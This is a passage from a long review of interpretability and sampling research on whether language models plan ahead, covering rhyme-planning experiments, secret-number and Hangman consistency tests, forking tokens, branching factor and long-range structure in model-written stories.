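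Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the two larger models, steered lines departed from the original wording sooner than lines sampled at random without steering, but in the two smallest models they departed no sooner.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the new wording suited the new rhyme. They cut the last word off each steered line and its original version, and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the steered line around that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when finishing that line, but it did so about equally often with either line. They concluded that these models do little backward planning for couplets.

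However, this test may hide a real difference because the steering stayed on. Suppose steering produces the new rhyme after any wording in 40% of couplets and never produces it in the other 60%. Both kinds of line would then score 40%, even if one suited the new rhyme much better.

Hanna and Ameisen also had the models finish the lines without steering. The models produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time from the original lines and about 60% of the time from the steered lines. This gap may not mean that the steered wording suited the old rhyme less well, because the researchers had included only couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, which guaranteed the original lines a score close to 100%. A fairer comparison would use fresh, unsteered lines that the model wrote after the same first line. Still, the results for the larger models slightly favour backward planning on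 both measures.

### Planning a phrase at a time

In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular word instead of a sound. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was already active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night". Such features seemed to appear when the rhyming word needed a few words before it.

The researchers tested whether these features could shape the words before their target by turning them up in prose, where no rhyme was needed. They gave the models the first 5 to 15 tokens of sentences from simple children's stories. In one story about a girl, the model normally wrote "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature turned up, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". A feature for "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

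Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether each steered text contained the target word, whether it was coherent up to that word, and whether the earlier words had changed to suit it. A Claude model judged coherence, and the researchers judged the changes in wording on a sample. Larger models included the target word more often and changed the earlier words to suit it more often, but even the largest met all three conditions in at most 10% of cases. When the researchers turned a feature up too far, the model sometimes wrote the target word where it didn't fit, or wrote nothing else.

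These results suggest that models plan backward in a limited way, over two or three words. The researchers suspect that models do this by promoting familiar phrases that end in the planned word. But "in the night" is common enough for a model to have learned it as a unit. They faced the same objection over "an accountant", where they had "there is 1 dog left" as evidence against it. They have no similar example here, and they call for more study of what these features do.

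### From the rhyme word to the line break

Ma and Rui focused on which positions in the text carry rhyme information and whether the model uses it there. The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information from the rhyme word to the line break before starting the second line.

The researchers first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average, a distance at which their probes had failed on ordinary text. They compared the probes' accuracy at the line break with their accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the probes were more accurate at the line break, by a margin that grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the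 line break had a clear advantage in the largest models, but none in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

For activation patching, Ma and Rui paired first lines that were close in meaning but had different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model was continuing the "fright" line, they replaced its hidden state at one position with the corresponding one from the "fear" line. When this worked, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs and took 20 samples from each. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line ("and hoped that" in this example), so the experiment could not detect any effect on the line's opening.

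The table shows how often the rhyme switched when the researchers replaced the hidden states in every layer at the last word or the line break.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. Both its figures can be high because patching the last word in every layer also changes the information passed from it to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word had a strong effect in early layers, but that effect dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect of the line break rose at the same point and reached 63% at layer 33, a shift they call a *handoff*. They tested only five pairs of lines, so the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure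 is wide (48% to 78%), but the handoff was consistent across the pairs.

A few attention heads move information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so Ma and Rui patched several at once, starting with those that attended most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching three heads did almost nothing, but patching five changed the rhyme 46% of the time.

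To isolate one route through the model, they then put the hidden state for "fear" at the rhyme word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They inserted only those outputs into an ordinary run on the "fright" line. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The other models seem to keep attending to the rhyme word itself as they write. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, yet replacing everything at that position left the rhyme unchanged. Attention may have copied the information there without later positions using it.

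Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma-3 27B and in Gemma-2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain the handoff, because a model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break and one with 70 billion does not. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Gemma-3 models treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama models merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models show no handoff.

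Gemma2 9B also has a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond specially to line breaks.

Even Gemma3 27B doesn't need the line break to rhyme. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the last word, but failed when they blocked both.

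Evidence from the smallest models is mixed. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem missing only its last word, which had to rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that sound in Gemma and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46%, but only at the final position, just before the model had to write the word. At that point, a feature that promotes "around" could raise that word's probability without any planning.

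In a later note, Jacopin reported that the same change at the line break had no effect in these models, which agrees with Ma and Rui. But Jacopin also tried the kind of steering vectors that Maar and colleagues used, and they produced the target rhyme in Gemma 2 2B less than 0.5% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with a universal mechanism that starts at 1 billion parameters. The prompts may partly explain the disagreement, since Gemma 2 2B never rhymed after a single line and needed an example couplet first.

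### Why the conclusions differ

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 from four families, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 14 from three families, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Intervention | Adding an average difference at one token | Suppressing the features for one rhyme and turning up those for another | Replacing a hidden state with one from a different first line |
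| Position | Last word or line break, whichever works better | End of the first line | Last word and line break separately |
| Test of the words before the rhyme | Finishing the line with no first line and no steering | Finishing the line with the first line present, mainly under steering | None |
| Standard for success | The line leads to its rhyme more often than chance | The steered line leads to the new rhyme more often than the original line does | The line break controls the rhyme |

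All three studies found that a change at the end of the first line can alter the rhyme. Much of their disagreement is about where that change must work to count as evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues accept an effect at the last word, so all their models show at least some planning. If they had required a strong effect at the line break, only four of their 23 models would have passed (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B). That would have been close to Ma and Rui's result.

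The conflict over backward planning is more serious, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and found that the models' lines lead up to the rhyme. But the two studies use very different standards. In Maar and colleagues' test, a line can beat chance if only its last word or two favour the rhyme, as "golden" favours "light". Hanna and Ameisen's comparison requires a difference large enough to remain visible under strong steering.

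Hanna and Ameisen's intervention could also understate backward planning. By their own account, their rule for identifying rhyme features misses many of them, so part of the old rhyme probably survived the steering. The other study could overstate backward planning, because it steered with the average difference between two sets of lines, which may reflect more than their sound.

Most of these results fit the view that open models of this size can take the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, mostly use it late in the second, and sometimes adjust the last few words to suit it. That is less than Haiku did with the carrot couplet, where changing the planned word altered the structure of the line. The difference may come from the models' size or training, but also from the choice of examples, since Lindsey and colleagues built their account around a few couplets they could trace well.

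### Looking back and planning ahead

If a model reads "stayed" just before it writes "laid", it is using a word already in the text to choose the next one. It does the same when it looks back at "keys" to choose "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", and few people would say that it planned "are" when it reached "keys". The "-ayed" sound is a property of the coming rhyme, so it can satisfy a definition of forward planning, but "stayed" already has that sound. The sound also doesn't determine whether the line will end in "laid", "fade" or "shade".

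A model that looked back at "stayed" at every step, and chose each word so that a rhyme would come naturally, would be planning backward from the rhyme even if it stored no plan at the line break. Conversely, Gemma-3 27B could copy the sound to the line break but not use it until the last word, in which case it would not be planning. The handoff is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for planning, which depends on when the rhyme begins to affect the choice of words.

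Swapping first lines would test this without steering. Ma and Rui's pairs suit this test because the two first lines in each pair mean nearly the same thing. After the line ending in "fright", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". A researcher would remove "night", put the rest after the line ending in "fear", and have the model finish it. For comparison, the model would also finish lines it had originally written to follow the "fear" line, including those that had failed to rhyme.

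If models look back for a rhyme only when they reach the end of the line, they should rhyme equally well from both kinds of line. If they prepare for the rhyme earlier, they should do worse after the swap, because "dawn would end the" suits "night" much better than any word that rhymes with "fear". Removing the last three or five words instead of one would show how early the preparation begins.

Such a test still could not show whether a model plans a sound or a specific word. To find out, researchers would have to change the planned word but keep the rhyme, for example from "night" to "light", and intervene only at the end of the first line. They could then cut the last word of the new line and use the regeneration test to see which of the two words the rest of the line makes more likely. Maar and colleagues have tried the first half of this experiment, with weak results in Gemma2 9B and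 stronger ones in Gemma3 27B, but they reported only how the line ended.

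## Whether a model keeps one continuation in view or many

At the line break in the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", so it represented two possible endings before writing one of them. A model could instead commit to a single ending that early, or represent no ending and only choose the next word. We would expect partly different results in these three cases when a model continues the same text many times.

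Suppose a story breaks off after "One day, a terrible" and a model continues it 100 times. The text determines the hidden states, so they are the same at that point in all 100 runs. If they represent only a dragon, nearly all the stories should have one, except for a few in which sampling happened to draw an unlikely token. If they represent a dragon, a storm and a giant with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the stories should divide in roughly those proportions.

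As with the choice between "a" and "an", sampling can't show whether the model represented these alternatives or had only learned how often each word follows "terrible". It can only give evidence that the model hadn't settled on one word in advance. Even if all 100 samples contained "dragon", the model might have chosen the word only when it reached it.

### Thinking of a number

In the comments on *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word*, one reader proposed a test in which ChatGPT is asked to think of a number between 1 and 100, reply only "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about the number. The reader believed that ChatGPT would not yet have chosen a number when it said "Ready", and that different questions could lead to different numbers. Another reader doubted that ChatGPT would even answer consistently. A third considered the dispute unscientific because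 consistent answers would not prove either side right.

The reader asked why a story should be any different. Someone replied that a model writes a story without further input, whereas each question about the number adds new text. The reader then imagined a model playing both sides of the guessing game. The other commenter still thought the model would have no number at "Ready", but would have something like a plan covering several possible conversations, with some questions more likely than others and different numbers to go with them.

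Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how to settle part of the dispute. The test runs the game many times at a temperature of zero, so that the text and hidden states are identical in every run, and raises the temperature only for the answer to the last question, which asks for the number. If some runs end with 3 and others with 7, the model cannot have picked 3 at the start of some runs and 7 at the start of others. It could still have favoured one number, as long as that number was the same in every run. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of such favourites in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the answer was typically near the top of the lens readings before Sonnet revealed it. The important question is whether a favourite is firm enough to control the later answers.

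Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate copies of the conversation, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, repeating each question 200 times. If a model always has exactly one number in mind and answers truthfully, its ten probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, because they almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, close to the correct value, and said yes most often to 7. But its total was 2.18 when there were three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when there were 20, so the good result for ten looks like a coincidence.

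The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. Any single guess is probably wrong, so a model that has learned to reject guesses will do so whether or not it represents a number.

In another of their games, the model had to secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stored choice. But when they told GPT-4o which object it had chosen and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions therefore seem to have had another cause.

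*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers across copies of the same game. The model hosted a game of Hangman for four turns, and the researchers then copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In the others, they asked about five candidates that fitted the clues, including the word the model had revealed in the first copy. To pass, the model had to confirm its own word and reject the rest. Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the researchers deleted the models' private reasoning after each turn, and in 82% to 98% when they kept it. Keeping the reasoning let the models look up the word in it.

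Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model which sees only the public conversation can't both leave the secret open and answer consistently with it. If two words fit the conversation so far, some guess will require a different answer for each, but the model's probabilities will be the same whichever word is the secret. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret, so it doesn't apply to a model that always chooses "jazz" after the same opening, because that choice follows from the text. The low scores suggest that these models did not reliably do even that, although one of them often failed by denying every candidate, which could again reflect a general tendency to answer no.

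In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking the model directly what it had chosen. They gave it ten numbers or ten objects, told it to pick one secretly, and had a second model question it. After every answer, they asked the first model for its choice in a separate copy of the conversation. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o changed its choice at least once in every game. It changed its choice on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects.

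Shkolnikov objects that such a reply shows only what a model favours after reading the question, not what it believed before. That is a fair reason not to treat the reply as a direct report of an earlier belief, but asking about a firm choice should not change it. Training can also make the choice firmer. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers steady, it changed its choice on 14% of turns instead of 37%.

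A model could even play such games perfectly without ever committing to an answer. In Bulls and Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, then tells the guesser how many digits of each guess are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes a host that, at each turn, works out every number that fits its past answers, picks one at random, uses it to score the current guess, and forgets it. This host never contradicts itself, and its games have exactly the same probabilities as those of a host who chose a number at random before the first guess. In simulations, the guesser needed 5.92 attempts on average against either host.

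This host has many weighted continuations in view and is committed to none of them, and nobody could discover that from its answers. ChatGPT Voice played much worse. The researchers played five games with it in November 2026, and it contradicted itself in all of them, by the seventh answer at the latest. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it said that only two digits were right. Before the first contradiction, its answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. Some of the errors may have come from difficulty comparing digits, and five games with one product are a small sample.

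All these games require the model to make a private, arbitrary choice, which writing a story seldom requires. If the prompt and the opening already make a happy ending likely, the model can work out the same ending again at every token. The games therefore provide little evidence about whether an expected ending influences the words before it.

### Branches not taken

*Internal Planning in Language Models* looks for alternatives inside the model. Its researchers trained small transformers on each task and compared two sets of hidden states. The first contained everything the model had computed over the prompt, in every layer but the last. The second was the top-layer state from which the model chose each later token. These states contain too many numbers to compare directly, so a separate network compressed each set into one code from a fixed list. The researchers then counted how often each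 pair of codes occurred together and calculated the *mutual information*:

I(A; B) = Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that code a for the prompt occurs with code b for the later choice. The mutual information is one bit if each code has two equally common values and one code determines the other, and zero if the codes are unrelated. The compression discards some information, so the researchers compared mutual information only within an experiment and did not treat it as a direct measure of planning.

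In the first task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, in which nearby tokens largely determine what can come next. The shared information for the token ten places ahead was about a fifth of that for the next token.

In the second task, the prompt listed the links of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. On paths of four nodes, the prompt states shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the choice of the first, as would be expected if the model worked backward from the goal. On paths of six nodes, the shared information was fairly high for all the intermediate nodes.

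The longer reach on graphs may not reflect planning, though. The prompt contains every link, and the model can use it again at each later choice. The two sets of states could share information just because both depend on the same links, even if the model computed the later nodes only when it reached them.

Comparing the branches is more revealing. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For graphs the model solved, the researchers measured how much information the prompt states shared with the correct path the model did not write, and divided this by the information the states shared with the decoy. If the states only recorded the links, the ratio should be close to 1.

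| Path length | Training | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.6 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.3 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.5 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.8 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models had evidently distinguished the unused path from the decoy before writing anything. This suggests that they represented several possible continuations rather than one, at least on the shorter paths. It doesn't show that they weighed the two correct paths against each other. A model that traced links backward from the goal would mark the nodes on both paths and could then follow whichever it happened to start on. The researchers did not alter the states to test whether the unused path affected the choice.

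*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) does this for a single line of play. It examines Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token, in positions where the best move depends on what follows it. Patching the hidden state at the square where the network would move on its following turn strongly reduced its preference for the correct first move, while patching most other squares had little effect. A probe could also identify that later move 92% of the time in positions with one clearly best line. Unlike the path-finding study, this one shows both that the later move can be read from the network and that it helps cause the choice of the first.

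### Where continuations diverge

If a model has committed to an outcome, replacing one likely word with another should seldom change it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had the model write a response using the most likely token at every step. At each position, they then tried every alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and had the model finish each version 30 times. A second model recorded the final answers, which gave the probability of each outcome at every point in the original response. The procedure used about a million tokens per response, so they analysed only 30 examples from each of seven tasks.

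In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost all continuations after that ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Bigelow and colleagues call such positions *forking tokens*. Some were much less obvious, as in a problem about the cost of electricity where the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or continued with an ordinary word.

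A statistical test for sudden changes gave very different results for different tasks.

| Task | Responses with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Maths problems (two sets) | 27% and 30% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Stories with one of two set endings | 7% |

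The low figure for stories seems to support Benzon's idea that the course of a story is clear from early on, though the prompt made this easier by supplying the first sentence and both possible endings. The stories that Bigelow and colleagues followed mostly stayed on course, but the program could easily have drawn a word that led to the other ending. They estimated that it had, on average, only a 27% chance of finishing a story without drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome. With two possible endings, their threshold for a great change corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points in the probability of each ending.

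Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models decide what to say as they go. They point out that a person who mistakenly says "hole" instead of "hotel" won't usually change the story to fit, whereas a model might. Their results are evidence against the model making a binding decision before the fork. But the results don't show whether GPT-3.5 represented both actresses or neither before it sampled "Mia".

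Forks are also evidence about whether a model settles the outcome of a text before its wording. In the multiple-choice questions, the letter task and one of the maths sets, many sudden changes came near the end. In one physics problem, the answer was still undecided when the model began to write the number, with a probability of 54% for "9" as the first digit and 29% for "8". But the answer to a calculation depends on the working, so a late change is less surprising there than in the genre of a story.

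Other outcomes settle before the model states them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it put the verdict at the end of a five-line answer. At each earlier token, they calculated how probable the model would make "yes" and "no" if the verdict came next:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The verdict counted as settled once one answer had at least 88% of the combined probability and kept the lead until the model wrote its verdict. This happened 17 tokens before the verdict on average, and 31 tokens before it on a task that compared two sums. The preference matched the verdict the model later gave, even when that verdict was wrong.

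The written working could explain part of this lead, because a verdict is easy to predict once the relevant sum is in the text. The lead was also shorter when the researchers used a cleaner format. Steering could shift the preference but did not reliably change the verdict. If a response is stopped midway and rerun at a temperature of zero, the model always reproduces the same ending, whether or not it had already decided on it. The method avoids the mistake of treating that match as proof of an early decision.

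### Why the choices narrow

The number of likely next tokens usually falls as a model writes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the *branching factor*, which is based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the whole continuation and N is its length in tokens. B would be 4 if the model always had four equally likely tokens to choose from, and close to 1 if one token were nearly certain at every step.

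Yang and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per prompt from several Llama models and measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It usually fell as the text grew. It was also two to five times lower in chat models than in the base models they came from, and sometimes ten times lower at the start of a response (about 1.2 instead of 12). This helps to explain why changing the temperature affects chat models less.

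A low branching factor still allows many different texts. With a factor of 1.2, a continuation of 300 tokens has as much uncertainty as a choice among about 6 × 10²³ equally likely texts (1.2³⁰⁰). These might all tell the same story in different words or tell very different stories.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues support the explanation that conditioning on more of its own text is enough to narrow a model's choices. This is simpler than their first suggestion, that the falling branching factor could mean the model has some plan to follow. The factor fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, which gives a model no subject to develop. When they replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue, the factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own words.

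Probability theory also predicts some narrowing in any model. As in the hidden-variable example, each added token can, on average, only reduce uncertainty about a fixed feature of the finished text, such as whether it ends happily. Progressive determination also requires the narrowing to happen in a particular order. The branching factor can't test that order because it combines uncertainty about plot and wording.

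Another experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some support to the idea that early choices constrain later ones. They had a base model, Llama-3-70B, write responses, with a small chat model supplying a word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. The researchers infer that a few words in the style of a chat assistant, such as "Sure", can lead a base model into a narrow range of responses that it had already learned. The opening words, once in the text, would then settle the general kind of response, and the model would not need to have decided on it before writing them.

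Yang and colleagues also cut a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and had the model finish them again. Accuracy fell sharply, especially after the later cut, which they interpret as a sign that the model had committed to a path. But by the chain rule of probability, if a model writes both the opening and the new ending with the same settings, the finished answers have the same distribution as ordinary ones, so their average accuracy can't change. The drop must come from some other difference, such as the choice of answers to cut or the settings for the new endings.

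Chat models also tend to repeat whole phrases from one response to the next. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared many responses to the same prompt from models trained with human feedback. These models concentrated probability on *anchor spans*, stretches of text that recurred across many responses. They were also worse than their base versions at predicting arbitrary documents. The researchers propose that the spans serve as an implicit blueprint, which keeps a long response coherent by limiting how far it can drift.

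Of the three sampling results, this one looks most like evidence that the model settles an outline before the details. Several spans that recur together suggest a shared structure, which a falling branching factor does not. But training with human feedback could also produce these spans by making stock phrases more probable, each of which makes the next one likely. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by looking at the words before a span. If the same span follows many different wordings, and suppressing an early representation of the span changes the words leading up to it, the model is writing towards the span. If the span appears only after the same few words, the model may just be continuing a familiar phrase.

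## Long-range structure in the text that models produce

Stock phrases may hold a response together for a few paragraphs, but a long story also needs connections between distant chapters. Researchers can look for these connections in the finished text without access to the model. If a model works from the subject of a text down to its words, distant words should be related through the larger units that contain them. However, text written in other ways could show the same pattern.

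### Chains and trees

A simple measure of these connections is mutual information, which here is the average number of bits of information that one symbol (a letter or word) gives about another symbol d places away. Researchers used the same measure to compare hidden states in the path-finding experiments.

In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) worked out how this quantity falls with distance in two kinds of artificial text, chains and trees. In a chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. In a tree, one symbol at the top produces two symbols below it, each of these produces two more, and so on down to the bottom row, which is the text. The top symbol is like the subject of a text, and the rows in between are like its sections and sentences, so a tree is a simple model of progressive determination.

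The dependence between two symbols shrinks with every link that separates them. In a chain, symbols d places apart are separated by d links. In a binary tree, the shortest route between two symbols goes up to their nearest common ancestor and back down. A branch with k levels ends in 2^k symbols, so the nearest common ancestor of two symbols d places apart is typically about log₂(d) levels up, and the route has about 2 log₂(d) links.

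Suppose there are two equally common symbols and each link multiplies the correlation by 0.8. When the correlation is weak, mutual information is proportional to its square, so each link multiplies the mutual information by 0.64.

| Distance | Links in the chain | Squared correlation | Links in the tree | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.0008 | 8 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.0000000000004 | 12 | 0.0047 |

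Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, give a factor of about 0.72 for converting to bits. When the distance grows from 16 places to 64, the information falls by a factor of about six in the tree and about two billion in the chain. The decline is exponential in the chain but follows a *power law* in the tree, because 0.64^(2 log₂(d)) equals d^(−1.29).

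Lin and Tegmark also proved that the information still falls exponentially if the chain has a hidden state, such as a topic, that changes from word to word with fixed probabilities and can eventually get from any value to any other. If the hidden state never changes, like the kind of text in the fairy tale and recipe example, the information can level off at a constant. A power law therefore seems to require structure on many scales, such as the segments, sentences and phrases of a story.

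### Measurements on human and model text

Human text roughly follows a power law. Lin and Tegmark found one in English Wikipedia, in articles from *Slate* magazine and in a large collection of French text. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), strong correlations between characters fade within about 5 to 10 characters, but weak ones extend over thousands.

Lin and Tegmark then trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on Wikipedia and had it generate a million characters. Its text had about as much mutual information as the original at short distances, but significantly less at long distances.

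Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, found a similar loss in two small transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini. Each model continued the opening of *Moby-Dick* until the text was 10,000 words or word pieces long, ten times at each of several temperatures. Mikhaylovskiy represented each word by a vector for its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were at different distances. At low temperatures, the models fell into repetitive loops. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the similarity followed a power law at distances up to about 2,000 words, but not beyond. Even within that range, the pattern was reliable in Qwen's texts only at 0.7. The models had to keep writing even if the story had reached a natural end, which probably made their texts less connected than usual.

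Over shorter distances, model text can depend more on what came before than human text does. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) had Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B write more than 240,000 articles, each matched with a human one. They measured how surprising each token was to a language model, and how strongly the surprises at one point depended on earlier ones. They summarised this dependence with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 if there is none, approaches 1 if the text is very predictable, and is about 0.65 for human text.

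When the pretrained models continued a text at a temperature of 1, their text tended to have higher exponents than human text. It was also less *self-similar*, meaning the pattern of surprises looked less alike in short and long stretches. One would expect a text with sections inside sections to be somewhat self-similar. The larger models came closer to human text on both measures. However, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner cut every article to 400 tokens, so their results apply more to paragraphs than to whole documents.

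Text with more long-range dependence isn't necessarily better organised. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, a language model gave lower marks to articles from settings with high Hurst exponents. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a text that repeats one randomly chosen word forever. Any one word is enough to infer every other, at any distance, yet a program could write the text by copying the previous word each time.

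Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, studied much longer texts, using 100 stories from each of four GPT models. The average story length ranged from 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 601,000 for GPT-5. Tanaka-Ishii compared the stories with human texts of matching lengths from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books.

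The method counts repeated blocks of characters. The word "banana" contains five blocks of two letters (ba, an, na, an, na), three of them distinct, so it has two repetitions. Human authors keep reusing the same names and expressions, which limits how fast the variety of blocks grows as the blocks get longer. On average, this growth rate was stable across human texts of very different lengths. In the GPT stories, it was higher for larger models, and for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 it was well above the human level.

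Tanaka-Ishii infers that these models reuse earlier material less than human authors do and rely more on structure they generate locally, but the analysis doesn't identify the cause. In one example novel, repetitions stopped at blocks of about 60 characters, so the method measures the reuse of wording more directly than plot organisation.

### Plots

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared the plots themselves in *StoryScope*. They used a language model to work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 human short stories. Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the same prompts. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time.

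A classifier that used only the answers about narrative, not style, distinguished human stories from model stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. The models' stories over-explained their themes and tended to have tidy plots with a single line of action. The human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices, and varied more from one another.

Revelations in the human stories also tended to make the reader reinterpret earlier scenes more than those in the models' stories did. Bachmann and Nagarajan's story about a double agent has to prepare for such a revelation, and they conjectured that training on the next token would not teach models to do this. Russell and colleagues' result supports the conjecture only weakly, because the prompts did not necessarily call for such a twist, and later training may have made the models favor simple plots even if they could write more complicated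 ones.

Language models also reuse plot elements. *Echoes in AI* (2025) compared stories with alternative continuations written by language models. Plot elements from Llama 3's stories often reappeared in other continuations by both Llama 3 and GPT-4, while those from human stories rarely did. After an unusual element, the models' stories were more likely to return immediately to familiar ones, whereas human stories often stayed unusual. If a model had introduced the unusual element to set up a later event, we would expect the story to build on it.

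In *CriticaLLM* (2026), several models each wrote 200 plots for a role-playing game from a prompt that fixed the theme and main characters. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the average similarity between plots was above 0.7 for every model. The antagonists varied more. This fits progressive determination, which predicts that repeated samples will agree more on the plot than on the details. But 200 plots written by people under the same constraints might also be quite similar.

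*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that models writing Chinese web fiction stick to simple plot templates. It describes the plots using 34 standard events, adapted from Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian folk tales. The templates resemble the five segments that Benzon found in ChatGPT's stories. They are good evidence that the texts have larger units in a regular order. But as with ChatGPT's stories, a model could produce this order just by recognising, at each point, which stage the story has reached.

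### Contradictions in long stories

Long stories can also fail in a more basic way, by contradicting themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone. In *Lost in Stories*, they gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, o4-mini, to check the results for contradictions.

| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
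|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.30 |

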